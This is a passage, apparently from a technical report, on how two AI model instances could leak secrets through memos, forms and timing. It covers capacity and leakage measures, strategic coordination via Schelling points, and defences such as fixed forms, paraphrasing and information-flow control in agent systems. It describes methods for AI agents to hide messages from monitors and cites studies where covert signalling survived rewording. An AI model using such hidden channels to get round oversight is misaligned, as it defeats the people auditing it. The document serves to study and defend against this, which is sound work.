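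The **rate of a known scheme** shows what at least one method can achieve, such as the 60 bits per memo from a free yes-or-no choice in every ten words. The rate depends on what changes to the text the scheme must survive. According to the same paper, watermarks, which are hidden marks designed to withstand such changes, carry about one bit for every 128 bits of entropy. In a memo with 800 bits of entropy, that is about six bits, compared with nearly 800 for methods that work only if nobody changes the text. A better scheme may always turn up, so an auditor shouldn't report a known scheme's rate as a maximum. Tsai and Gligor's formula also gives the rate of one scheme, in which 0s and 1s are equally common.

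The **observed rate** is measured while the channel is in use. In experiments on Secure Xenix, Shieh found that measured rates were lower than the estimated maximums, because of noise and load from other users. In many tests of channels that work by using up a resource, no bits got through, because the computer became too slow.

Shieh also gives a formula for estimating the rate from a record of 0s and 1s. If *k* of *n* recorded signals were 0, Shieh estimates the probability that the next one will be 0 as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and calculates the entropy *H* from this. The rate is then *nH*/*T*, where *T* is the total time.

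Suppose the log lists 20 memos over 25 days, 15 forwarded after one day and five after two. The formula gives 0.68 bits per day, almost the full capacity of the timing channel. It would give the same result if illness and busy afternoons had caused all five delays, because it measures only how much the forwarding times vary. The auditor can't tell from the result whether anyone sent a message.

### Where the assumptions fail

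The calculations so far treat the channel as fixed, but its capacity changes as the analyst's habits change. If the analyst swaps the items in 0 to 10% of the memos, that channel carries between 0.53 and 1 bit per memo. An auditor who needs an upper bound should use 1 bit per memo.

The analyst is also hard to measure. The guide suggests repeating the measurement perhaps 100,000 times to find the minimum time a computer takes to switch between two programs. At 250 memos a year, collecting that many observations of the analyst would take 400 years.

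The calculations also assume that the auditor knows how likely A is to write each possible text. Yang and colleagues point out that a model's output doesn't have the stable statistics that standard theory assumes. In their experiments, entropy per token usually fell as a model continued writing and rose after unexpected input, such as news that an event had disrupted the model's plan. Cheng and colleagues found that entropy per token stayed steadier in fine-tuned models than in base models. A memo about a crisis could therefore hold more hidden information than an equally long memo about a quiet week.

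An entropy estimate from samples can also be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that a simple average over a limited number of samples misses rare choices, which is a dangerous error in an upper bound. If the auditor can't see A's probabilities, another model can score the memos instead. The average score, called cross-entropy, is never lower than the true entropy if the memos are a fair sample of what A normally writes. With enough memos, this method is therefore more likely to overstate than understate the room for hidden messages.

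Finally, capacity describes what a sender can achieve over many uses. A might never get close to it if the project ends after 60 memos, or if the company replaces A's model and B's code no longer works. An upper bound based on counting applies even to a single use, and it doesn't depend on stable habits or known probabilities. For example, one form with 729 possible versions can carry at most about 9.5 bits.

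## How much harm can a small capacity do?

A form that carries at most 9.5 bits can reveal the supplier but not the 128-bit key, so a limit that protects one secret may not protect another. American officials nevertheless began with limits in bits per second meant to suit most systems.

### The official limits

In *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of its 1985 criteria, the Department of Defense classed any bandwidth above 100 bits per second as "high" because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It seemed wrong to call a system secure if data could leak as fast as a terminal normally displayed them. The department considered bandwidths below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since reducing them further could slow the system for everyone. It also wanted systems to be able to audit any channel that might exceed 0.1 bits per second.

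Under the policy in the National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide, developers should eliminate channels faster than 0.1 bits per second where they can, slow the remaining ones to 1 bit per second or less where they can, and audit any that still exceed 0.1. They may ignore channels slower than 0.1. The Center conceded that the two thresholds were "not justified based on any specific policy". It based them on the drawbacks of slowing a channel and the speed of old terminals, not on the value of the data.

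Such limits can work badly for a channel like the daily memo. If the memo carries 800 hidden bits a day, its average bandwidth is less than 0.01 bits per second, which is a tenth of the rate that developers may ignore. Yet one memo could contain the supplier's identity and the whole key.

In the first of the Center's own two cases, a system processes satellite images of crops. Each image is about 2.1 million bits, and a job may include 10,000 images. A channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks one image in about 200 seconds and up to 18 in an hour, which is less than 0.2% of the images. An auditor is very likely to notice a channel that runs that long. The Center concludes that this site could ignore channels of 10,000 bits per second or more, which is 100,000 times the official threshold.

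In the second case, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in less than 11 minutes, so a thief could use the key for most of those eight hours. The Center suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, because leaking a whole key would then take at least eight hours.

Even that limit is too loose if the thief can test guesses, for example against an encrypted message. After four hours at 0.002 bits per second, the thief has about 29 of the key's 64 bits. The other 35 leave about 34 billion possible keys, and a computer that tests 100 million keys a second can try them all in under six minutes.

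The satellite case also has an exception, because the source of the images may be more secret than the images themselves. The Center suggests that trusted software may have to process the source separately. If the source is a 100-bit name, a channel of 10,000 bits per second leaks it in a hundredth of a second.

Factors other than bandwidth also matter. The Center would accept a fast leak from Top Secret to Secret in some systems where no information can leak below Secret. It also thinks people may prefer some noisy channels to noiseless ones, because auditors are less likely to correctly detect the use of the noisy ones.

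The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) no longer gives a maximum bandwidth for covert channels. Its control on the subject, which *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces, leaves each organisation to set its own. NIST also suggests measuring channels where the system is in use, to find out how much can leak before the organisation's work suffers. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control isn't part of NIST's low, moderate or high baselines, the sets of controls that it recommends as starting points. An organisation can therefore follow the high baseline without looking for covert channels.

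### Short messages over channels with no capacity

A limit on long-run capacity has a further problem, which Ira Moskowitz and Myong Kang of the US Naval Research Laboratory described in *Covert Channels – Here to Stay?* (1994). They imagine a noiseless channel that gets slower each time someone uses it. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

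*n* / (2ⁿ − 1)

This rate approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. But the channel still delivers four bits in 15 ticks without error.

If a tick is one working day, A could use this channel to send the supplier's identity in three weeks. Sending the key would take 2¹²⁸ − 1 working days, far longer than the age of the universe. The channel's capacity of zero correctly describes the danger to the key but doesn't measure the danger to the supplier's identity.

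Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. It combines the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and the fidelity of what arrives. The system's owner decides which combinations to tolerate and can tighten the criterion when the data become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang don't recommend particular values.

For the supplier, the company might decide that B must have at most a 50% chance of getting all four bits right within 20 working days. A channel that used the order of the memo's first two items would exceed this limit even if the analyst swapped them in one memo out of ten, because B would still get all four bits right 66% of the time after four memos.

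Fidelity needs a precise definition, because it could mean the share of bits that arrive correctly, which is 90% in this example, or the chance that the whole message is correct, which is 66%. The auditor also has to compare it with what B could do by guessing. A 66% chance of naming the supplier is more than ten times the chance of a blind guess.

### The chance of a correct guess

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), uses guessing as the basis for measuring a leak. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability that an adversary who makes the best possible guess gets it right in one try. If *V* is the vulnerability, the secret's min-entropy is −log₂ *V*. Min-entropy leakage is the resulting change in bits:

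leakage = log₂ (*V* after the message / *V* before it)

With 16 equally likely suppliers, the vulnerability (the chance of guessing the right one in one try) is 1/16. One reliable bit cuts the candidates to eight and raises the vulnerability to 1/8, so the leakage is one bit. Four reliable bits raise the vulnerability to 1.

For messages like these, min-entropy leakage and mutual information are equal. They differ when a message is noisy or arrives only sometimes. The third row of the table assumes that A sends the supplier's full identity with probability 1/8, whoever the supplier is, and that B can tell when A has sent it.

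| What A sends about the supplier | Mutual information | Chance that B guesses correctly | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 6.25% | 0 bits |
| One bit, correct 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 11.25% | 0.85 bits |
| Full identity, one time in eight | 0.5 bits | 18% | 1.52 bits |
| One reliable bit | 1 bit | 12.5% | 1 bit |
| Two reliable bits | 2 bits | 25% | 2 bits |
| Four reliable bits | 4 bits | 100% | 4 bits |

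The occasional full leak has the lowest mutual information of any message in the table, but it gives B a better chance of naming the supplier than one reliable bit does.

Two programs in Smith's paper show how large the gap can get. Both take a random 128-bit key. The first prints the whole key if its last three bits are all zero and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints the last 17 bits. The first leaks 16.2 bits by mutual information and the second leaks 17, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while the second leaves 2¹¹¹ possible keys. The first leaks 125 bits by min-entropy and the second leaks 17.

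The average number of guesses would be just as misleading for the first program. It is enormous because the adversary still has almost the whole key to find seven times out of eight. Smith acknowledges that allowing only one guess is crude, but points out that *m* guesses are at most *m* times as likely to succeed as one.

### What a guess is worth

An adversary may not need the exact secret. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage for such cases. The auditor chooses a gain function *g*, which assigns a value to each pair of guess and secret. The function can reward a close guess, a guess at one part or property of the secret, or success within several tries. The auditor then calculates g-leakage in the same way as min-entropy leakage, but uses the adversary's highest expected gain in place of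 the chance of a correct guess.

Suppose an outside partner can approach three suppliers to find out which one the company chose. Without a leak, the partner has a 3/16 chance of finding the chosen supplier. One bit from A raises this to 3/8, two bits raise it to 3/4, and three bits make it certain, so a fourth bit doesn't help this partner.

Dividing the attacker's expected gain after a leak by the gain before it can also hide how much harm the leak does. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim and colleagues describe a program that reveals the 10-bit password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000. The chance of guessing every user's password in one try rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. If the attacker needs only one password and can pick which user's to guess, the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.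 Both chances increase by a factor of 1,024, so the g-leakage is 10 bits in each case.

Leakage can also be measured as the difference between the attacker's expected gain with the leak and without it. If gains are in money, this difference is what the attacker can expect to earn from the leak, which the attacker can compare with the cost. One bit about the key doubles the chance of guessing it from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷, which is worth almost nothing. One bit about the supplier also doubles the chance of a correct guess, but that chance was much larger to begin with, so it rises by much more.

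The auditor often doesn't know what an adversary values or already knows, but one limit applies in every case where no guess has a negative gain. Suppose A can send only two different messages. B's expected gain after receiving one of them is the sum of two parts, one for each message. Neither part can exceed what B could expect from its best guess without a message, so the total is at most twice that amount. With 729 possible messages, as on the analyst's form, the total is at most 729 times that amount.

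The general version of this result is known as the "miracle" theorem (*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, 2019). A channel's min-capacity is its highest min-entropy leakage over all possible starting beliefs. Under the theorem, g-leakage can never exceed min-capacity, whatever the gain function. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) therefore calls min-capacity the most robust estimate of leakage.

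Alvim and colleagues proved in 2014 that a channel's capacity also limits leaks of facts that A never mentions but B can work out from what it already knows, such as the delay at the Korean port. The limit holds even if the auditor doesn't know what connections B can draw on.

### The strategic confinement argument

Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on bits may be a poor guide to harm when both ends of the channel can reason about what to send. In Lampson's example, an ordinary program has no reason to use the few bits it can hide in a bill for the most damaging part of the customer's data. A strategic program, one that reasons about its goals and other parties, can use them all to send one fact, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

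The receiver has to identify which fact the bits describe. Specifying the fact would use up capacity, but Schroeder de Witt argues that the two programs may not need to do so, because they share general knowledge that makes some answers stand out. Game theorists call such an answer a Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place might both go to the main railway station. If the same damaging fact stands out to both programs, the channel has to carry only its value, which may be a single bit.

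Schroeder de Witt accepts that the limit on bits remains true. His objection is to the further step from few bits to little harm. For a safety argument to take that step, he says it must also show one of three things:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The two parties lack the shared knowledge that would make a harmful fact stand out to both.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

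The third condition isn't strict enough. Suppose the harmful fact is a yes-or-no answer with even odds, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the analyst swaps the first two items in one memo out of ten, their order has a capacity of 0.53 bits per memo. That is below 1 bit, but B gets the answer right 90% of the time after a single memo. After two memos, the total capacity is above 1 bit. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact. An auditor should use that stricter requirement and apply it to everything A can send while the fact still matters.

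### How much of this is new?

Classical analysts allowed for a sender that chose what to leak. The National Computer Security Center wrote its guide with Trojan horses in mind, which are programs that appear useful but secretly work for someone else. The writer of a Trojan horse can decide in advance which fact it sends. The session-key calculation already assumes this, because it gives the time needed to leak the key rather than a random part of the computer's memory.

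Language models could reduce the planning this requires. The author of a Trojan horse has to know roughly what data it will find and has to write a receiver that uses the same code. A model could read a file that nobody had foreseen and then choose which fact to send. It could also do this without a human accomplice, if it had a reason to.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers who measure leakage also weigh bits by their value. He replies that their gain functions come from outside the model, whereas strategic agents choose for themselves which fact to exploit. This fairly describes a calculation with one gain function, but it is less convincing against the min-capacity theorem, which holds for every gain function, including any that A and B might choose.

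The theorem has an important exception, which is that it doesn't cover guesses that can leave the adversary worse off. Suppose the chosen supplier reads B's material and wants to know whether the company has an alternative. If the company has none, the supplier can raise its price and gain €100,000. If the company has one, raising the price loses the supplier a contract worth €150,000. At even odds, raising the price would lose €25,000 on average, so the supplier keeps its price and gains nothing. With one reliable bit, it can raise the price only when that is safe, which is worth €50,000 on average. No limit on the ratio between the two gains applies, because the gain without the bit is zero.

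So the note's conclusion is right about harm in euros, and it doesn't require much new mathematics. It is mainly useful for warning auditors not to stop once they have calculated a small capacity.

### Do models agree on what to send?

Schroeder de Witt cites three studies as evidence that language models coordinate well without talking to each other and settle on conventions that stand out. He says only that the studies make his assumption plausible. Choosing the same answer in a coordination game is easier than agreeing on both a fact in a confidential file and a way to encode it in a memo. He also cites preliminary work, some of it unpublished at the time, which suggests that independent agents' success in finding compatible schemes depends on shared material, repeated contact and common knowledge.

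Five models did not all read Lopez's symbol message the same way. This also suggests caution, although nobody had designed the message to carry one particular fact.

Instances A and B have more shared context to draw on than strangers would, because they are in regular contact and share documents. If they run on the same model, they also have much of the same general knowledge. The company could even accidentally point them to the same fact by putting the rule "never reveal or try to infer the supplier" in both sets of instructions.

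If B doesn't know which fact to expect, that is also only a small obstacle when there is plenty of capacity. If eight yes-or-no facts might be worth sending, A needs three extra bits to identify the one it is sending. That would matter on a channel of one bit a week, but not in a memo with room for 800 bits. The lack of a shared code is a much greater obstacle, because B then can't read the extra bits either. An auditor who relies on the second condition should therefore look for evidence about the code, and should test the models that the company actually uses.

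Schroeder de Witt doubts that better models will help the auditor as much as they help A and B, because a better monitor mostly improves detection and capacity reduction, and he questions whether reducing capacity limits harm. But the auditor can also use a capable model to search the confidential file for short, damaging facts and remove them before A reads it. For example, the auditor can remove a cryptographic key if A only needs to write a status report.

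### When ordinary limits are enough

Ordinary capacity limits work well when an adversary needs a large part of the data to do much damage. The table compares how long different secrets take to leak at three rates. The first is a continuous leak at the official threshold, and the other two assume 250 deliveries a year, each carrying as much as it can.

| Secret | At 0.1 bits per second | In memos with 800 hidden bits | On forms with 729 versions |
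|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 satellite images | About 6,600 years | About 105,000 years | About 8.8 million years |
| One satellite image | 243 days | 10.5 years | About 880 years |
| 128-bit key | 21 minutes | 1 memo | 14 forms |
| 64-bit key | 11 minutes | 1 memo | 7 forms |
| Supplier's identity | 40 seconds | 1 memo | 1 form |
| One yes-or-no fact | 10 seconds | 1 memo | 1 form |

The form makes the images safe for any practical purpose, although a compressed or blurred copy might be enough for an adversary. It also increases the time needed to leak the key from one day to nearly three weeks. If the company replaces the key every week, five forms can carry at most 47.5 of its 128 bits before it expires, leaving about 80 bits, which is far too many to guess. But the form does not protect the supplier's identity or a single yes-or-no fact.

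How much has to leak before it does harm depends on the fact as well as the file. A large set of medical records takes a long time to leak, but one bit can reveal whether a particular person has a certain diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt's other examples are whether someone belongs to a protected category or meets a security-sensitive criterion. For each file that A can read, the auditor therefore needs to list the short facts that would do the most damage and limit how much can leak about each one over the whole time it stays sensitive.

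## How can the bandwidth be limited, and at what cost?

According to the National Computer Security Center, developers can redesign a system to remove a covert channel, or leave the channel in place and use noise or delays to reduce its bandwidth. In a computer, these measures mostly add processing time. When an analyst carries memos between AI systems, the same measures take up staff time and make the memos less useful.

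### Separating what the instances share

Two programs can't signal through a disk quota if each has its own. The drawbacks of dividing up a resource depend on the resource. If developers split memory into fixed portions, one program may run short while another's portion goes unused, which can slow the whole system. Dividing up the names that Unix programs give to certain shared objects has only minor drawbacks. Some hardware, such as the connection between processors and memory, can't be split. The guide suggests sharing it in turns, so that only programs with the same security level run at the same time. If the waiting programs all have different levels, every processor but one sits idle.

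In the example, the company can give A and B separate logs, planning documents and saved memories. This closes the storage channels through those resources but leaves the one through the memo open. Someone then has to keep the two planning documents consistent, and any text they copy from A's document into B's can carry hidden information just as the memo can.

Developers can also remove the feature that causes a channel. For instance, an operator can stop a program from hiding data in a bill by setting the same fixed limits on everyone's use and no longer billing individual users. Similarly, the company can remove the channel created by the analyst's habit of dropping unedited items by always sending all six. Other features are harder to remove. The directory channel in Secure Xenix depends on a Unix rule against deleting directories that still contain files, and too many existing programs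 rely on that rule for developers to drop it.

### Adding noise

Many operating systems number each new process one higher than the last. A receiver can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive. If they aren't, another program has started a process in between. According to the National Computer Security Center, this channel typically carries 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce that to almost nothing, with almost no downside.

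Software can also shuffle the six items in the memo before it goes out. Their order then carries nothing from A, as long as B can't find out the original order. Alphabetical order works just as well and is easier to read. With either method, the most urgent item may come last.

"Fuzzy time" adds noise to timing channels by randomising the relationship between real time and the time programs can observe. It slowed a VAX, a computer common in the 1980s, by only 5–6%. But in *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code*, He and Gligor (1992) object that it also disrupts programs that legitimately need accurate timing, such as those that control equipment. They would use it only where timing channels are the main concern. Forwarding the memo at irregular times would have a similar effect, but only on timing differences much shorter than a day.

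Developers can also create interference deliberately, by running decoy processes that change a shared variable at random. This again reduces the bandwidth by up to about 75%, but the decoys take up computing time. A reduction of that size would not protect the key in the example, because if the memo can hide 800 bits, it could still hide 200 after the reduction.

### Delays, quotas and fixed schedules

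Developers can often add a delay where it rarely affects ordinary users. In channels that work by using up a resource, the system can delay only the error message that the receiver gets when the resource runs out. This hardly slows other programs, because they seldom get that error. The guide recommends making these delays adjustable, since the system may later run on faster hardware. It advises against delays for channels such as process numbers, which programs use constantly.

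A daily limit of 100 tokens on memo length would cut the hidden capacity from 800 bits a day to 100, at 1 bit per token. Sending the key would then take two days instead of one, but the supplier's identity would still fit in one memo. To spread the key over 20 working days, the limit would have to be about six tokens a day, too few for a status report. Delaying every memo by a day would not reduce the capacity, because B would still receive one memo each day.

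Kang and Moskowitz's Pump, first published in 1993, limits a timing channel in systems that are meant to pass messages only from a less secret computer to a more secret one. The receiver has to acknowledge each message, and it can signal to the sender by varying how quickly it does so. The Pump sits between the two computers, stores the messages, and sends the acknowledgements itself after random delays, so the exact time of each one reveals little. The average delay follows the receiver's recent speed, which keeps the sender from sending messages faster than the receiver can handle them.

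The memo travels the other way, from the more secret instance to the less secret one, so the Pump can't protect it. The idea is useful if the analyst also carries questions from B to A. The analyst can confirm receipt to B without waiting for A, so that A can't signal through the time it takes to accept a question. The drawback is that B won't know whether A has dealt with the question.

Aslan Askarov, Danfeng Zhang and Andrew Myers proposed a more general defence, predictive mitigation, in 2010. It holds a system's outputs and releases them on a schedule set in advance. As long as an output is ready for every slot, the timing reveals nothing. If one isn't ready, an observer learns something from the gap, and the defence switches to a slower schedule. The total leak through timing then grows at most with the square of the logarithm of the running time, rather than in proportion to the running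 time.

Suppose the office releases one memo each working day and doubles the interval between slots whenever A misses one. Missing *n* slots takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 days, so A can miss at most seven in a year of 250 working days. There are about 1.1 × 10¹³ ways to choose up to seven days out of 250. Timing can therefore carry at most 44 bits in the year, compared with 250 bits if A could send or withhold a memo every day.

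Even 44 bits is enough to reveal the supplier, since A can identify one of 16 suppliers by missing one of the first 16 slots. The penalty is also severe for an office. After seven misses, a memo would go out only once every 128 working days, and illness might have caused some of those misses. It is simpler to have software send something at four o'clock every day, whether or not A has finished.

The table matches the older measures with measures for carried text. The last three rows are covered in more detail below.

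| Older measure | Measure for carried text | What it narrows | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | Separate logs, documents and memories | Storage channels outside the memo | The memo and its timing | Duplicate work |
| Random identifiers | Shuffled or alphabetical items | Signals in the order of items | Wording, meaning and timing | Urgent items may come last |
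| Added delay | Daily quota on length | All signals inside the memo | Short secrets and side routes | Less detail |
| Fuzzy time and predictive mitigation | Fixed forwarding time | Timing channels | Everything inside the memo | Some news arrives late |
| The Pump | One-way flow, with receipts that don't depend on A | Timing of A's replies to B | The memo | B doesn't know what A has done |
| Removing a feature | Stripping layout and unusual characters | Signals in formatting | Wording, meaning and timing | Lost tables and emphasis |
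| Decoy processes | Rewording by a person or separate model | Signals in word choice | Meaning, tone and timing | Time and factual errors |
| Removing a feature | Form with fixed options | All signals inside the text, down to a known limit | Short secrets and side routes | Lost detail |

### A form with three fields

Suppose the company replaces the memo with a daily form about deliveries, budget and schedule. Each field has the same four options: "on track", "at risk", "late" and "unclear". The number of possible forms is

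4 × 4 × 4 = 64 = 2⁶

so each form carries at most 6 bits. The key has 128 bits, and 128 / 6 is about 21.3, so sending all of it takes at least 22 working days. The supplier's identity needs only 4 bits, so A can send it on the first day.

This limit holds however intelligent A and B are and whatever code they share. B can react only to what it receives, and in *n* days it receives one of at most 64ⁿ possible sequences of forms. After 21 days there are at most 2¹²⁶ possible sequences for 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so B has at most a one-in-four chance of naming the right key.

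The key is at risk sooner if someone can test guesses. After fifteen forms, 38 bits are still unknown, and a computer testing 100 million keys a second could try every remaining key in about 46 minutes. Replacing the key every week would prevent this.

The calculation also assumes that A can't affect when the form arrives or whether every field has an entry. The limit rises quickly if it can:

| What A can choose | Possible outcomes per day | Bits per day | Working days for the key |
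|---|---|---|---|
| The three entries | 64 | 6 | 22 |
| The entries, and whether to leave any field blank | 125 | 7.0 | 19 |
| The entries and one of eight delivery hours | 512 | 9 | 15 |
| All of these | 1,000 | 10.0 | 13 |

The company can prevent this by having software send the form at a fixed time and enter "unclear" in any field that is blank, invalid or late. A blank field then looks the same as one where A chose "unclear", so there are still only 64 outcomes. *L3M* (2026) describes an AI agent system that uses this rule when an isolated model reads a bug report. The model may answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the program treats any other answer, a failure or a timeout as "unclear".

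A comment box would undo the limit. The company also has to set the options in advance, because if A could write new ones, it could signal through their wording.

A smaller form only delays the leak of the supplier's identity, since one yes-or-no field a day would carry it in four days. To protect a secret that small, the company can remove it from the file before A reads it, or the analyst can check every entry against independent records. If the records allow only one correct entry, A cannot signal through its choice of entry. The analyst would then be doing much of A's work, as with Lampson's masking for prose, but checking three entries takes far less time than writing 600 words.

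### Restricted answers in AI agent systems

Developers of AI agents use similar limits, mainly to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. The company in the example wants to stop secrets from leaking instead, but both aims depend on how much one model can convey to another.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which labels each piece of data by how secret and how trustworthy it is. Anything a model writes after reading several pieces of data gets the most restrictive of their labels, and FIDES checks the labels before it lets the agent take an action such as sending an email. FIDES can also keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, by storing the text under a variable name and letting a separate, isolated model answer questions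 about it.

FIDES can also restrict the type of answer. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of the untrusted text to one bit per answer, so an auditor would also have to count the questions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on simulated tasks in four settings, without attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

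| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES did better than the ordinary agent in every setting except travel, but it completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks. These results measure the performance lost by using labels and hidden text. They don't cover restricted answers, which the tested version left out because most of the tasks didn't need them. FIDES also doesn't stop leaks through timing or the order of the agent's actions.

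*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) measured how restricting answers affects an agent's success rate. In its design, an isolated model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists. For online shopping, the isolated model turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the agent's success rate hardly changed, at 22.4% compared with 21.8% for an unrestricted agent. For scheduling meetings, the isolated model passed on a list of time slots, and the rates were 91% and 90%. For fixing software bugs, it passed on file numbers, line numbers and categories, and the success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to details in the bug reports that only ordinary language could convey.

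A daily status report is probably closer to scheduling than to bug fixing, because the partners need only a few standard facts. A message about an unusual problem, such as a dispute over who pays for a damaged shipment, would lose much more. Choosing the fields also takes work. Jacob and colleagues had to test extensively to find a suitable set for the bug reports.

Restrictions that stop injected instructions may still allow a leak. Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers because a number can't be a command. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also allows them when an agent asks about hidden parts of a web page. But one 39-digit number can hold any 128-bit key, so an auditor has to limit the range of every number. For example, two scores from 0 to 10 together carry at most 6.9 bits.

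Another option is to allow free text but keep it short. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), one agent read untrusted bug reports and sent hints to a second agent that tried to fix the bugs. The second agent fixed none of the 232 bugs without hints and 62.5% with hints of up to 100 characters. A single unrestricted agent fixed 61.2%, and the pair cost about twice as much to run as the single agent. The hints could be short because the first agent could see what the second had already done and had to supply only what was missing.

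A company could apply the same idea by asking A to report only what has changed since the previous day. But at the earlier estimate of 0.8 bits per character, 100 characters of normal English can carry about 80 bits. One such message could name the supplier and two could carry the key, so capping the length limits the channel much less than the form does.

### When every output counts as secret

Another drawback of labels is that they spread. Once A has read the confidential file, a system like FIDES has to label everything A writes as confidential, even a sentence about the weather. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in groups of agents, without running any language models. In one test, five agents shared a 20-step task in which four steps introduced sensitive data. Routing all messages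 through a central agent, rather than letting the agents communicate directly, raised the share of steps with a sensitive label by about 5 percentage points. Giving the sensitive steps to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to declassify information. In the example, the analyst does this, and the form limits how much each decision can release.

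Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that people who get frequent approval requests may start approving them without thinking. They extended FIDES by giving the planning model the rules, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the new version completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. They left out a general option to declassify data because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation. A person approves the particular action instead.

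### How much survives rewording?

If the company wants to keep the memo, software can at least standardise its spacing, punctuation marks and layout. This takes little effort, but the choice of words can carry far more hidden information than the formatting, and someone has to reword the text to reduce that amount.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes an instruction for paraphrasing text with a language model. The model must keep every fact, qualification and shade of tone but replace the wording, sentence structure and formatting. A model that follows this instruction perfectly will therefore preserve any signal in the tone or the choice of facts.

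Tests for *IdeaLens* (2026), a tool that looks for AI-generated ideas in long texts, show that content can survive a large change in wording. A model outlined 1,000 documents and then reworded the outlines. The reworded outlines shared less than 1% of their five-word sequences with the documents. Yet when software compared meanings, 99.2% of the original outline items were closest to their own reworded versions. A good rewording would therefore keep the Korean port, as a summary probably would.

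*Despite Instructions* (2026) measures how well AI agents can communicate covertly when a separate agent rewords their messages. When the rewording began after the agents had established a channel, the receiver's success rate fell from 98.8% to 45%. In three other games, messages were reworded from the start. The agents did worse at first, but by the sixtieth round the receiver was right 75% of the time in one game and 87.5% in the other two, compared with 100% without rewording.

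Three games is a small sample, but the results suggest that a company shouldn't rely on a test from the first week. Success also fell in all three games when the receiver had no record of earlier exchanges. The company could therefore clear B's record each day, though it would then have to give B its instructions and background again.

Rewording also introduced errors. In one case, it changed a message that logs were available into one that they were under active review. The researchers found that in 28 of 160 rewrites, the original was consistent with the public report and the rewrite kept its facts. Rewording didn't necessarily spoil all of the other 132, because some of the originals may already have been inconsistent with the report. Among the 28, the number of correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so rewording can disrupt a signal without changing the facts.

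An analyst who rewords the memo personally can check the facts at the same time, but the typing alone would take more than 60 hours a year. A model is faster, though the company then has to consider what that model might add. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised the second model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect appeared even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

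That result concerns training, so it doesn't show that B would pick up a preference just by reading a memo. It would matter if the company later trained a model on its reworded memos. Rewording may not remove traits from training data. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers paraphrased the prompts in such data, and the trait still passed in many cases. Rewording the answers might have had a larger effect, but they didn't do that.

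The model that rewords the memo should also have no access to the confidential file, or it becomes another possible sender. Even then, A's wording can influence how it rewords the memo. The company can avoid this by having the model write a short memo from the completed form alone. B would get readable prose, but by the data-processing inequality it could reveal no more about A's secrets than the form's 6 bits. For the software bugs, Jacob and colleagues similarly had a model that had never seen the bug reports write repair plans in ordinary English from the restricted answers.

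## Can an audit detect that a channel is being used?

Rewording a memo or replacing it with a form narrows a channel without closing it, so the company may still want to know whether A is using what remains. Developers of secure operating systems faced the same problem. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide treats auditing as a deterrent, which leaves the channel open but discourages people from using it because they might be detected. The deterrent was weakened by the American criteria, which required a system to be able to audit its storage channels but didn't require anyone to audit them.

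### The classical requirements

The audit records have to contain enough information to identify the sender, the receiver and each use of a channel, or at least of each type of channel. The audit should be impossible to evade and should avoid false alarms, since auditors who get many of them can't tell covert use from ordinary activity. Once auditors know that someone has used a channel, they can estimate its actual bandwidth from the same records.

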